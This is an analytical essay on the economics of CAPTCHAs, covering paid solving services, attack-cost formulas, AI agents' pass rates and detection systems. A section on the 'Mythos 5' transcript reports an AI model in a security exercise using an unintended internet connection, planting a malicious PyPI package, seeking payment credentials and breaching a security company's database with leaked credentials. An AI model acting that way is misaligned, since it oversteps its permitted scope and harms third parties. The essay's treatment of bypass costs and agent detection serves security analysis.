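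Researchers published the first candidate for general programs in 2013. According to the short history of the field in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), one early line of constructions turned a program of size s into one whose size grew roughly as s^10.92, and later work reduced this to s^5. Even at s^5, a program of size 1,000 would grow to around 10^15, ignoring constant factors.

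The theory has since improved a great deal. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-founded assumptions, though their construction is also far from efficient. Other candidates, based on mathematical objects called lattices, are meant to resist quantum computers. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note that these candidates all rest on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

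Speed remains the obstacle to using obfuscation. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimated that they had made one step of the process at least 2^118 times faster. But that step now accounts for less than 10^−31 percent of the estimated running time, and the rest is still slow. In the June 2026 revision of the paper, they describe obfuscation as "far from practical".

PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap from a team at the Ethereum Foundation, scheduled the obfuscation of a program with at least 64 bits of input for the third quarter of 2026. Anyone can hide the workings of a program with very short inputs by replacing it with a table of its outputs. For a 64-bit input, the table would need about 18 billion billion rows, so obfuscating such a program would be real progress. A CAPTCHA generator would be harder to obfuscate because it also has to draw pictures.

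The bank doesn't have to wait for any of this, because it makes its own CAPTCHA and can check the answer. It would need a proof of human work only if someone else had to check the effort later, for example if the proof were attached to a message for a recipient who had never dealt with the sender. The human-work unit is useful in both cases.

### Paid solvers

Blocki and Zhou knew that spammers paid workers to solve CAPTCHAs in bulk. They did not consider this a break, because "human effort was involved to find the solution". If a HumanCoin miner hires ten people to solve ten CAPTCHAs, those people have done ten units of work, so the count is right. They added that workers who felt underpaid could mine coins for themselves.

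That makes sense for a currency, which only has to limit how fast people can make coins. But the bank cares who solved the CAPTCHA, and m is the same whether it was the finance director or a stranger.

### When software does part of the work

These definitions work best when programs almost never pass. An attacker whose program sometimes passes will try it first and call in a person only if it fails. Blocki and colleagues allowed for this in their budget for password guessers, who can save money by having software answer some puzzles. If the software gets the puzzle for the correct password wrong, the attacker moves on without noticing. That risk disappears at a gate, because the attacker learns from a refusal that the answer was wrong.

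Suppose the program passes the whole test with probability q, the machine pass rate, and the attacker can let it try r times before a person has to step in. The program fails once with probability 1 − q, and fails r times in a row with probability (1 − q)^r. Only then does a person solve the test, at a cost of one unit. On average, therefore:

human work per gate = (1 − q)^r units

With q = 0.3 and r = 3, the result is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 units. With q = 0.9, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 units. At any single gate the attacker needs either one unit or none, so a person has to help at about one gate in three in the first case and one in a thousand in the second. The table gives the number of units for 1,000 gates.

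| Machine pass rate | 1 machine attempt | 3 machine attempts | 10 machine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 729 | 349 |
| 30% | 700 | 343 | 28 |
| 50% | 500 | 125 | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 1 | almost 0 |

Under Blocki and Zhou's definition, the CAPTCHA would be broken in every one of these cases, since m units of human help always yield more than m solutions. But an attacker facing 1,000 gates might need 729 units in one case and only one in another. At two minutes a unit, that is about 24 hours of work compared with two minutes.

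The number of attempts matters as much as the pass rate. A program that passes only 10% of the time removes almost two-thirds of the human work if it gets ten tries. Pinkas and Sander's remedy of asking for more tests doesn't help much against a program with a high pass rate. If the bank required two separate tests and allowed three machine attempts at each, the human work needed with the 90% program would rise from 0.001 to only 0.002 units.

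Machine attempts also cost money. The program makes (1 − (1 − q)^r)/q attempts per gate on average, which is 2.19 for the 30% program and 1.11 for the 90% program when r = 3. Following Blocki and colleagues' budget, the attacker's total cost per gate is this average times the price of a machine attempt, plus (1 − q)^r times the price of a human solve.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Real programs may be good at some kinds of puzzle and unable to solve others. If a program passes 60% of the time on half the gates and never on the other half, its overall pass rate is 30%. Three attempts then leave 0.532 units of human work per gate, rather than the 0.343 the formula gives, because retrying doesn't help on the puzzles the program can't solve. If the bank showed the identical puzzle after each failure and the program always gave the same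 answer, the figure would stay at 0.7 regardless of the number of retries.

It also assumes that the person passes on the first try. If people pass 90% of attempts and can retry until they pass, the human work rises by a ninth, from 0.343 to 0.381 units.

Finally, the bank has to allow at least r + 1 attempts, so that the person still gets a turn after the program has failed. The bank can't see who is answering, so it can only limit the total number of attempts. If it allowed only one, the attacker would have to choose between paying for a unit of human work and risking the attempt on the program. But a finance director who passes 90% of the time would then have one in ten of her own payments refused, the same rate as an attacker who used the program that passes 90% of the time.

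## What does hired human solving cost?

Solving services sell answers by the thousand, and their prices make it possible to convert a count of human work into dollars.

### The market in 2010

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, traced the trade back to a 2006 advertisement for a full-time CAPTCHA solver, which drew bids of about $10 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. Wages then fell as employers moved recruiting from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Advertisements offered up to $10 per 1,000 in 2007, about $1.50 in mid-2008 and $1 in mid-2009. By 2010, $0.75 was common and some workers earned $0.50.

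Motoyama and colleagues tested what customers of eight solving services got for their money. They collected 26 kinds of CAPTCHA, nearly all distorted text from popular websites, and sent one image to all eight services at the same time every five minutes. Most of these tests ran for three to four months, with up to 28,303 requests per service. They never used the answers on the websites. They had no answer key, so they treated the most common answer as correct. A manual check of 1,025 images put this method's error rate at just over 8%.

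Retail prices ranged from $1 to $20 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, and $2 was common. The median answer arrived in 14 seconds, and three-quarters arrived within 20 seconds. At seven of the eight services, 86–89% of answers were correct. The $20 service was faster than the $2 one but no more accurate. Accuracy varied more with the kind of CAPTCHA, with median error rates ranging from 5% for PayPal's to 57% for those of Youku, a Chinese video site.

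The researchers also used images to ask workers, in 14 languages, for the current time. Of the 1,583 usable replies, 78% matched the time zone that covers China. At one service, the 100 best-paid workers averaged $106 in December 2009 and $47 the next month, after the service cut its bonuses. Pay was no better in 2017. For *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA* (2017), the security company F5 signed up with a solving service as a worker and earned about $0.0004 per answer. At six seconds per answer, that comes to $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

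In 2010, hired people were also cheaper than software. Motoyama and colleagues imagined a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved a new kind of CAPTCHA 30% of the time. For the same $10,000, workers at $0.50 per 1,000 correct answers would supply 20 million. The program would need more than 65 million attempts to match that, and the website could change its puzzle long before then. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried software and found it "a big waste of time".

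### Prices in 2026

Customers still pay about the same for human solving, even though photographs and background scoring have largely replaced distorted text. *ThermoCAPTCHA* gives a stable range of $1 to $4 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs solved.

In *Broken Gates* (2026), Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues tested seven services with advertised prices of $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 solves. They ran 100 trials for each combination of service and challenge, and counted an answer as correct only if the company behind the CAPTCHA accepted it. xpay's *CapSolver pricing* (2026) reproduces one service's May price list by type of challenge, but it is a third party's copy, so individual prices may be wrong.

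The table lists these prices next to the time ordinary users need. The user times come from *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,400 people solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs. The hCaptcha prices come from the two services that Ousat and colleagues found offering to solve hCaptcha, and the other prices come from the CapSolver list.

| Challenge | Price per 1,000 | Answers accepted | Median wait for a bought answer | Ordinary user's time |
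|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | $0.40 | not tested | not tested | 9–15 s |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | $0.80 | 100% | 49–53 s | 3–5 s for the checkbox, 15–26 s with photographs |
| GeeTest slider | $1.20 | not tested | not tested | 28–30 s |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | $1.20 | 100% | 14–17 s | no puzzle |
| hCaptcha | $1.80–$2.99 | 100% on easy, 58–100% on hard | 55 s on easy, 93 s on hard | 18–32 s |
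| reCAPTCHA v3 | $1.00 | 0–63% | 18 s | no puzzle |

A low price is no use if the website rejects the answer. CapSolver lists reCAPTCHA v3 at $1 per 1,000 solves, but none of its answers reached the usual passing score in tests by Ousat and colleagues.

The waiting times also suggest that some of these answers involve no human work. For reCAPTCHA v2, the fastest services answered in under ten seconds and the slowest took about two minutes. Ousat and colleagues interpret the fast answers as a sign of software, and the slow ones as consistent with either human workers or a real browser. Customers receive the same thing in every case, so the 2026 price of an answer is the price of getting past the test, which may be lower than the price of a person's effort. Some software has no fee per solve, including a program in *Robot Visions* (2026) that passed 92.6% of reCAPTCHA sessions. *COGNITION*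 (2025) put general AI models at under 10 cents per success on the easier types.

### What attackers buy

Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, in *C-FRAME*, found a way to identify the websites that customers of solving services were attacking. A modern CAPTCHA is tied to a particular website, so the service has to give its workers the site's address. The researchers set up four worker accounts at two services and recorded the addresses. Their software made each puzzle fail to load so that they would not solve any for an attacker.

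Over 92 days between March and August 2023, they recorded 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 sites. They read through the addresses of the most frequently attacked sites and sorted the attacks into 34 categories:

- **Spam and scams** accounted for about 327,000 requests. Twitter alone received about 255,000, most of them attempts to create accounts.
- **Abuse of offers and services** accounted for about 67,000. Examples include downloading pirated files, collecting free trials and grabbing delivery shifts before other drivers could.
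- **Data collection** and other uses without clear malicious intent accounted for about 10,000, many of them on government websites.
- **Fraud** accounted for about 8,000. This included 1,632 requests for event tickets, which rose sharply when tickets for popular concerts went on sale, and 845 for identity fraud, with a bank among the targets.

At $2 per 1,000, all 425,257 answers would cost about $850. The researchers saw only 21 requests aimed at settlement websites, where people can claim a share of the money from a lawsuit, and those would cost about four cents in total.

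These are requests for answers, and Nguyen and colleagues could not tell how many of the attacks succeeded, because a website may catch a bot by other means after it passes the CAPTCHA. Four worker accounts also receive only part of the requests that the two services handle.

### What the same work costs an ordinary user

CAPTCHA solving times depend on who is solving and why. In the 2023 study by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, people took 27% longer on average when the CAPTCHA was part of creating an account than when they had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. Solving time also rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age. In a follow-up experiment, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, although they were being paid.

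*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) recorded how long people took to pass reCAPTCHA v2 when they didn't know they were in a study. The data cover 13 months on a university's page for creating accounts and resetting passwords. Across 9,141 solves by more than 3,600 people, the checkbox took 1.85 seconds on average and a challenge with photographs took 10.3 seconds. Google doesn't tell websites which visitors saw photographs, so the researchers assumed that the slowest 20% had. Nearly all the users were students, and the page used the easiest setting, so other people would probably take longer. *VIPER Strike* (2026) reports similar times. Ten students and staff, aged 20 to 35, took 6.6 to 7.8 seconds per puzzle on four newer systems that test visual reasoning, and got 88–95% right.

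*Dazed & Confused* also estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA v2, worth $6.1 billion in unpaid wages. The total is rough because it depends on an assumption about how many people see a reCAPTCHA each day. The two figures imply a wage of about $7.45 an hour, which makes ten seconds of an ordinary user's time worth about two cents. An attacker can buy the same answer for a fifth of a cent. For a user who earns $60 an hour, the ten seconds are worth 17 cents, more than 80 times what the attacker pays.

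### From solves to money

The cost of an attack follows from four numbers:

cost = gates × solves per gate × price per solve ÷ accuracy

Accuracy here means the share of bought answers that are both right and on time. Motoyama and colleagues give the example of a service that charges $2 per 1,000 answers and returns 70% correctly within 30 seconds. A customer pays $2 ÷ 0.70 = $2.86 for 1,000 useful answers. Services did not charge for answers that customers reported as wrong, so a customer who claimed every refund would pay less.

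Under Pinkas and Sander's login scheme, an attacker needed an average of 25,000 solved tests to find one password among a million. The table shows the cost of those tests at old and current rates.

| Rate | Price per 1,000 | Accuracy | Cost to find one password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, cheapest services | $1.00 | 87% | $29 |
| 2010, common price | $2.00 | 87% | $57 |
| 2010, most expensive service | $20.00 | 89% | $562 |
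| 2026, reCAPTCHA v2 | $0.80 | 100% | $20 |
| 2026, hard hCaptcha at the less accurate service | $2.99 | 58% | $129 |

The rule slightly understates the cost in this case, because an attacker who fails the test for the correct password moves on without realizing the password was correct. At 87% accuracy, this happens 13% of the time, and the attacker then has to go through the whole list again. That raises the average to about 32,500 tests, or $65 instead of $57 at the common 2010 price.

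Hiring solvers also saves time. The largest service that Motoyama and colleagues measured returned 27 to 41 answers a second. At that rate, it could finish one person's 21 hours of solving in 10 to 15 minutes if the login server accepted guesses that quickly.

If a gate requires several answers at once, the accuracy in the formula has to be the chance of passing the whole gate. Workers who answer 90% of challenges correctly and charge $2 per 1,000 almost always pass a gate that requires 14 right answers out of 20, so each pass costs an attacker about four cents. If all 20 answers have to be right, the same workers pass only 12.2% of the time and the cost rises to 33 cents.

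The formula also gives a price for Blocki and Zhou's human-work unit, which they set at about two minutes. Twelve ten-second CAPTCHAs take that long and cost 2.4 cents at $2 per 1,000, so a proof of human work that takes 32 units on average would cost about 77 cents. This assumes that price rises in proportion to solving time. One piece of evidence for this is that a 2010 service charged double when it added a puzzle about telling cats from dogs, which took its workers 2.3 times as long as ordinary text CAPTCHAs.

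### What the price leaves out

Attackers can't always buy as many answers as they can afford, or use all the answers they buy.

Tight deadlines can raise the price of hired solving. Google's CAPTCHAs give a successful visitor a token, a short code that the website checks, and the token expires after two minutes, so an attacker can't stockpile answers. A website could also limit the time allowed to solve the puzzle. Ordinary users take 18 to 32 seconds on hCaptcha, while the median bought answer to a hard hCaptcha puzzle takes 93 seconds. But the website would have to start the clock when it sends the challenge, and a limit that catches most hired workers would also catch some slow honest users. In 2010, most services could meet a 25-second limit cheaply. For answers within eight seconds, the $20 service was better value than a $2 one, because so few of the cheaper service's answers arrived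 in time.

Motoyama and colleagues measured the capacity of five services, the smallest of which returned four answers a second. At busy times of day, answers took about five seconds longer, and one service turned away many requests at its basic price. When the researchers raised their bid from $2 to $5 per 1,000 answers, that service's output rose from 8 to 18 answers a second. A sudden large attack can therefore cost more per answer than the listed price.

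Many forums in 2010 blocked a network address after five to seven failed attempts. A worker who is right 87% of the time makes a fifth mistake after about 38 attempts on average, having passed 33 times. A program that is right 30% of the time makes its fifth mistake after about seven attempts, having passed twice. This kind of limit therefore restricts inaccurate software much more than hired people.

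Workers need time to learn a new type of puzzle. Motoyama and colleagues made their own version of the cats-and-dogs puzzle and sent it to the services for 12 days. The most expensive service solved 40% and improved over that time, the next best solved 20%, and most of the others solved less than 7%. Another service added official support for the puzzle five weeks after Microsoft began using it. It charged $4 per 1,000 puzzles and was 46.5% accurate. At that accuracy, 1,000 correct answers cost $8.60, compared with about $2.20 for the service's ordinary CAPTCHAs. A website that often changes its puzzle can keep the price up, but its own users also have to learn each new one.

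### Does a fraction of a cent deter anyone?

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is best understood as an economic obstacle. It reduces the profit from every attempt, so some attacks stop being worthwhile, but it doesn't stop a determined attacker. For email spam, they cited an earlier estimate that one message advertising pharmaceuticals earned about $0.00001. At $1 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, a spammer who pays to have one solved to open an email account has to send 100 messages from it to break even. They warned that the revenue estimate came from a single study of a different way of sending spam.

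On this view, a website can combine the CAPTCHA with more expensive checks and save those for visitors who are about to make a profit. For instance, an email company could shut down a spammer's account before the hundredth message. In 2010, Google was already asking some people to confirm by text message when it saw repeated sign-ups from one address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per 1,000 on the underground market, had become hard to find at any price.

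The fee matters more when an attacker needs many solves for each success. F5 considers an attacker who tries a million stolen usernames and passwords on another website. At $1 per 1,000, the CAPTCHAs cost $1,000. If 1.5% of the passwords work, the attacker gets 15,000 accounts for about seven cents each. Guessing a password from scratch under Pinkas and Sander's scheme costs $29 at the same price, which is probably more than most accounts are worth to a thief. An attacker who needs only one solve to approve a $50,000 transfer pays a tenth of a cent.

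Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, a blog post from the early years of the trade, asks whether a fee of $0.002 "deters enough bad behavior". Its author thought that data could settle the question, but that perhaps nobody had the data yet. The researcher Rick Wash replied that making CAPTCHAs harder no longer helps. Extra difficulty screens out attackers only if it burdens them more than honest users, and he argued that hired solving makes the burden equal. The solving times and wages above suggest that honest users bear the greater burden, because ten seconds of their time is worth at least ten times what an attacker pays for ten seconds of a worker's.

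There is still little direct evidence on deterrence. hCaptcha (2026) says its CAPTCHAs raise attackers' costs and slow them down enough to reduce the total number of attacks, but it sells CAPTCHAs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that solving services could survive only if their customers earned more than they paid. That explains why the 425,257 requests exist, but not how many other attacks the fee prevented, since an attacker who decided not to pay would never have appeared in their data.

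## How well do AI agents pass these tests without human help?

The human work an attacker still needs depends on the machine pass rate. In 2026, several groups measured this rate for general-purpose AI agents, which look at a web page and then click, drag and type as a human visitor would. The measured rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the test.

### Ten kinds of puzzle

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight agents on Humanity's Last Line of Verification, a benchmark with ten kinds of puzzle. In the simplest, the agent types the characters it sees in a picture. In others, it drags a slider or a jigsaw piece into place, picks every photograph that shows a given thing, clicks icons in a stated order, or swaps misplaced tiles until a picture is whole. The agent acts, sees how the page changes, and continues until it submits an answer or runs out of steps, attempts or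 time, with a limit of 20 minutes per puzzle.

Song and colleagues also made the task harder by surrounding the puzzles with irrelevant or misleading page content, making more difficult versions of five kinds of puzzle, and checking the record of clicks and drags for eight kinds. The last two columns of the table cover those eight kinds, first without and then with that check.

| Agent | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder versions | Right answer | Right answer and valid record |
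|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5V, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen-Max | 9–20% | 9–21% | 0–10% | 1–12% | 1–3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least 96% of the puzzles in eight of the ten kinds on clean pages. It did much worse at rearranging a small board (63%) and clicking icons in order (55.5%). Four of the agents read every distorted text correctly, so a gate that used only distorted text would not slow those four down.

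The harder versions made a bigger difference than the table suggests. Opus 4.6 averaged 97.8% on the same five kinds of puzzle at normal difficulty and 62% on the harder ones. But Song and colleagues don't report pass rates for people. If people also find the harder puzzles difficult, a bank that used them would mostly turn away more of its own customers.

The check on clicks and drags was meant to show whether a correct answer came from a genuine attempt. For example, the agent has to move a slider to the gap in a continuous drag, and every tile swap has to be a legal move. Under this check, Opus 4.6's score on the tile puzzle fell from 96.5% to zero, and Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook it in average score.

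That drop is less reassuring than it looks. The check examines how the agent operates the page, so an agent can work out the right answer and still fail because of how its software moves the pointer, which developers may be able to fix without a better model. Some of the differences are also noise. GPT-5.4 solved 36.5% of tile puzzles without the check and 50.3% with it, although a stricter rule can't make a puzzle easier. Song and colleagues ran the conditions in separate batches, so chance or a different set of puzzles could explain the rise.

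An attacker can also pick the best agent for each puzzle, which would raise the average pass rate from 90% to 92.5% on clean pages and from 45% to 49% with the check. A website can respond by choosing the puzzles agents are worst at. On the ordered icons, no agent did better than 55.5%, or 20.3% with the check. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so these rates are probably already too low.

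### Systems that watch the visitor

Many websites show a puzzle only when background scoring marks the visitor as suspicious. In October 2026 the company Proof of Human tested five such detection systems with three AI agents. Cloudflare Turnstile flagged none of the runs as automated. hCaptcha flagged 0% to 16%, depending on the agent, and Google's reCAPTCHA v3 flagged 72% to 100%.

Proof of Human sells one of the five systems and benefits when its competitors score badly, which makes the high figure for reCAPTCHA v3 more credible. But the samples are small, so a system that flagged none of the runs could still catch an agent occasionally.

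The result for reCAPTCHA v3 also conflicts with an earlier one. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, which promotes a detector of the same name, reported that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect agents that used real browsers, such as OpenAI's Operator. Google may have improved reCAPTCHA v3 since then, or the newer test may have used agents that are easier to detect.

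hCaptcha's own account is more favourable. In a February 2026 post, hCaptcha called its CAPTCHAs "highly effective" against bots and agents. The two assessments may not conflict, since puzzles can reduce the total number of attacks even if the system flags few individual agents.

Some evidence from outside the industry suggests that agents behave differently enough from people to be detected. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded 720 visits to web pages by 12 people, six conventional bots and three agents, all doing shopping tasks. They trained four classifiers on 40 features that a website can observe. On a task that was not in the training data, the classifiers sorted visits correctly 95.8% of the time on average. The classifiers had apparently been trained on the same agents, so an unfamiliar or disguised agent could be harder to detect.

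A bank using any of these systems as a gate would also need to know how often the system flags real customers. The bank would have to refuse payments from flagged visits too, since flagging alone doesn't stop them.

### The Mythos 5 transcript

In September 2026 Anthropic published the full transcript of a security exercise that had gone wrong. Its model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and it needed an account to do so.

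The sign-up page had a CAPTCHA. The transcript is 1,022 pages long (Capelouto, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, 2026). According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), pages 45 to 140 were about getting past the CAPTCHA, as were pages 480 to 505, when the model tried to log back in.

InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a model that easily read a picture of five letters but had far more trouble with a puzzle that asked for the odd animal out. It spent a long time comparing two almost identical crocodiles. Even when it found the right answer, the website kept rejecting it, because the model took more than two minutes to reason and the token that went with the answer had expired by then.

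According to Anthropic's report, the model eventually registered an account and published three versions of its package, between about the 1,395th and the 1,450th of its 1,881 actions. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Much of the coverage wrongly presented this as a powerful model failing to solve a simple puzzle, and InternetUA's introduction even credits ordinary bot protection with stopping it.

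The CAPTCHA therefore delayed the agent but did not stop it, and nobody had to solve anything for it. The CAPTCHA caused only part of the delay, because from about action 85 to action 560 the model was mostly trying to obtain an email address and a phone number.

In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) compares the transcript with unofficial reports that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had completed all 48 levels of a browser game of parody CAPTCHAs. He concludes that it is "hard to know what to believe right now". One reader replied that he couldn't get past level 4.

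### Why the results differ

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a November benchmark from Google researchers, helps explain the mixed results. It has 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and giving the models more time to think reduced these much less than it reduced errors on text.

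These questions are not CAPTCHAs, and answering them requires no clicking or dragging. But the weakness in visual perception fits results from other tests. Mythos 5 could read letters but couldn't reliably compare two crocodiles. Five of the eight agents that Song and colleagues tested were perfect or nearly perfect on text but much worse on icons.

Time limits matter because models usually improve their answers by thinking for longer. Longer thinking helps little on picture puzzles and can use up the time allowed, as it did for Mythos 5. Song and colleagues allowed 20 minutes, but a Google CAPTCHA token lasts only two, so some of the successes they counted might have come too late on a real website. A website could set a limit well below two minutes, but a faster model would meet it.

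An agent's chance of passing depends on how many right answers in a row the bank requires and whether it allows retries. Requiring a long run of right answers will often stop a model that is right most of the time, but it can stop people more often. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets 20 in a row right 54% of the time, compared with 12% for a person who is right 90% of the time. Kelly and colleagues found that models could solve nearly every question in at least one of several tries, so the same model will usually get through if the bank allows retries.

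### How much work is left for people

The measured rates can go into the formula for mixed attacks, in which a program makes r attempts and a person steps in only if they all fail. The table uses results from Song and colleagues to show how many human solves an attacker would need to pass 1,000 gates.

| Test and agent | Machine pass rate | After 1 machine attempt | After 3 machine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
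| All ten kinds, clean page, Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 100 | 1 |
| Harder versions, Opus 4.6 | 62.0% | 380 | 55 |
| Ordered icons, Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 445 | 88 |
| With the check on clicks and drags, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 550 | 166 |
| With the check on clicks and drags, Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 762 | 442 |

The first row underestimates how many human solves the attacker needs, because the formula treats every puzzle as equally difficult for the program. Opus 4.6 almost never fails at eight of the kinds but often fails at the other two, the ordered icons and the board. Applying the formula to each kind separately and averaging the results gives 14 human solves per 1,000 gates after three attempts, rather than one solve. Nearly all of the 14 are for those two kinds. If a website used only those two, the attacker would need about 69.

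For the detection systems, the share of runs that were not flagged can be used as the machine pass rate if the website refuses every flagged visitor. An attacker using the agent that did best against reCAPTCHA v3 would need a person at about 720 of every 1,000 gates. Against Turnstile, the attacker would need no human help. Retrying probably wouldn't help much, since a system that detects an agent once is likely to detect it again.

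### The cheaper of two prices

An attacker who can use either software or hired workers will choose whichever costs less. Suppose a machine attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, while a human solve costs h. Trying the program first costs c + (1 − q)h on average, because the attacker has to pay a person whenever the program fails. This is less than h only if:

c/q < h

The left side, c/q, is the average cost of a machine success. If the attacker can retry freely, passing the gate therefore costs the smaller of c/q and h. If h is $0.002 and a program passes 90% of the time, a machine attempt is worth making only if it costs less than $0.0018.

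Machine solving has no clear market price. *COGNITION* estimates that general AI models can solve the easier puzzles for under 10 cents per success. Solving services charge far less, but they sell answers from both people and software, so their rates give only an upper limit on what software costs them. Somebody who already has a specialised program, like the one in *Robot Visions*, pays only to run it.

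A general-purpose agent is probably an expensive way to pass a CAPTCHA. At 5 cents per success, it costs 25 times as much as a hired worker at $2 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. Mythos 5 is an extreme case. The two stretches of the transcript (pages 45–140 and 480–505) total about 120 pages, or 60,000 tokens at roughly 500 tokens a page. A token is a piece of a word, and AI companies charge for text by the token. To match the $0.003 price of a hired answer to a hard hCaptcha puzzle, the model would have to cost 5 cents per million tokens, far less than AI companies charge for their strongest models.

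But Mythos 5 had no money. Anthropic reports that it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials so it could pay for a phone number. An agent without money can't hire workers at any price, so it has to rely on its own ability. Cost is also a poor predictor of what an agent will do if it isn't paying for its own computing time.

### Can a challenge be too expensive for AI?

Google's *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA* (Zhen and Hamilton, 2025) describes a new class of challenges designed to keep agents out by being "economically unviable for AI to solve at scale". It gives the example of a reseller who uses 10,000 agents to buy the entire stock of a new product.

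Suppose Google produced a puzzle that cost $1 to solve with an AI model. A reseller would pay $10,000 to solve it 10,000 times by machine. If people still found the puzzle easy, the reseller could instead hire workers at $0.003 per solve and pay $30. Once machine solving costs more than human solving, raising its cost further has no effect on the attacker. Hired workers can quickly and cheaply solve any puzzle that ordinary visitors can solve quickly.

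Zhen and Hamilton's main example avoids this problem because the visitor scans a QR code with a phone instead of solving a puzzle. The phone then provides evidence that "a unique human is present". They argue that software can't cheaply imitate a unique person using a unique piece of hardware. A hired worker needs a phone too, so this challenge could raise the price of human solving as well as machine solving.

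The reseller's costs depend on how often one phone can be used. If each purchase needed a different phone, and second-hand phones cost $50 each, 10,000 purchases would require $500,000 worth of phones. If each phone could be used 100 times, the reseller would need only 100 phones, worth $5,000, and could use them again to buy the next product. Renting a few seconds on phones that workers already own might cost much less than either. Zhen and Hamilton, who work on the product at Google, do not specify a limit on reuse or report any cost measurements.

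### Tests that only agents pass

Some websites now use tests meant to admit agents and keep people out. Browser Use, which makes software for web agents, uses one for sign-up. daily.dev's *Prove You Are a Robot* describes the test as maths problems written with random symbols and alternating capitals, which agents can read at once but people find impractical to read. An agent that solves one gets an access key and free use of the service.

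*aCAPTCHA* examines several earlier tests for agents that asked for calculations such as hashes or lists of prime numbers, and points out that a ten-line script could pass each of them without any AI. To exclude such scripts, Xu and Li use long passages of text with questions about the facts in them. Eight language models answered 96.5% correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens per challenge. The test doesn't try to exclude people, and a person could pass one that did by pasting the question into a chatbot.

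## Does a cost measured against bulk abuse protect a single high-risk action?

If a CAPTCHA is an economic obstacle, as Motoyama and colleagues argue, it works whenever the attacker's revenue can't cover the cost of solving it. For a single gated action, the gate therefore deters when:

cost of passing > chance of success × value of the action

The chance of success here is the chance that an attacker who has passed the gate gets to keep the proceeds.

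### Spam and the $50,000 payment

Suppose a spammer wants to post a million messages, each worth $0.001 to him, or $1,000 in total. If every message needs a solved CAPTCHA at $2 per 1,000, the solves cost $2,000. He would lose $1,000, so the gate deters him.

The margin is thin, though. The same spammer would make $200 at $0.80 per 1,000, the 2026 list price for solving reCAPTCHA v2. A few attackers who can still profit may also account for most of the traffic. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that five to ten of his thousands of customers generated 75% of its traffic.

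The thief at the bank's gate needs only one solve, which costs $0.002 and releases $50,000. Even if the bank's other checks recovered the money in 999 of every 1,000 thefts, the expected gain per theft would be $50, or 25,000 times the cost of the solve. That cost would deter the thief only if his chance of keeping the money were below one in 25 million.

### Making the test harder

The bank could raise the cost by making the test longer. By F5's figures, a hired solver earns about $0.24 an hour, so the test would have to take about 208,000 hours, or 104 years of full-time work, to cost $50,000 in wages. Attackers pay the retail price, which includes the service's cut. At $2 per 1,000 ten-second answers, an hour of solving costs them $0.72, so the test would have to take about 69,000 hours.

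The finance director would have to do the same work for every genuine payment. If her time costs $60 an hour, 208,000 hours would cost $12.5 million, or 250 times the payment. Whatever the test's length, her time would cost 250 times as much as the solver's, because she earns 250 times the solver's wage. Suppose again that other checks defeat 999 of every 1,000 thefts. The test would then need to take only 208 hours, but each honest payment would still use $12,500 of her time.

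A gate on each message burdens spammers more than honest users because spammers have to pass it far more often. Someone who posts ten messages a day barely notices ten short puzzles, while a spammer has to solve a million. To make a single payment, a thief and a finance director each pass the gate once, so the thief doesn't face this extra work.

The table shows more realistic test lengths, assuming that the finance director approves 20 payments a day and that the price of hiring someone to solve a test rises in proportion to the time it takes.

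| Length of test | Attacker's cost | $50,000 divided by that cost | Time for 20 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $0.002 | 25 million | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 2 minutes | $0.024 | 2.1 million | 40 minutes |
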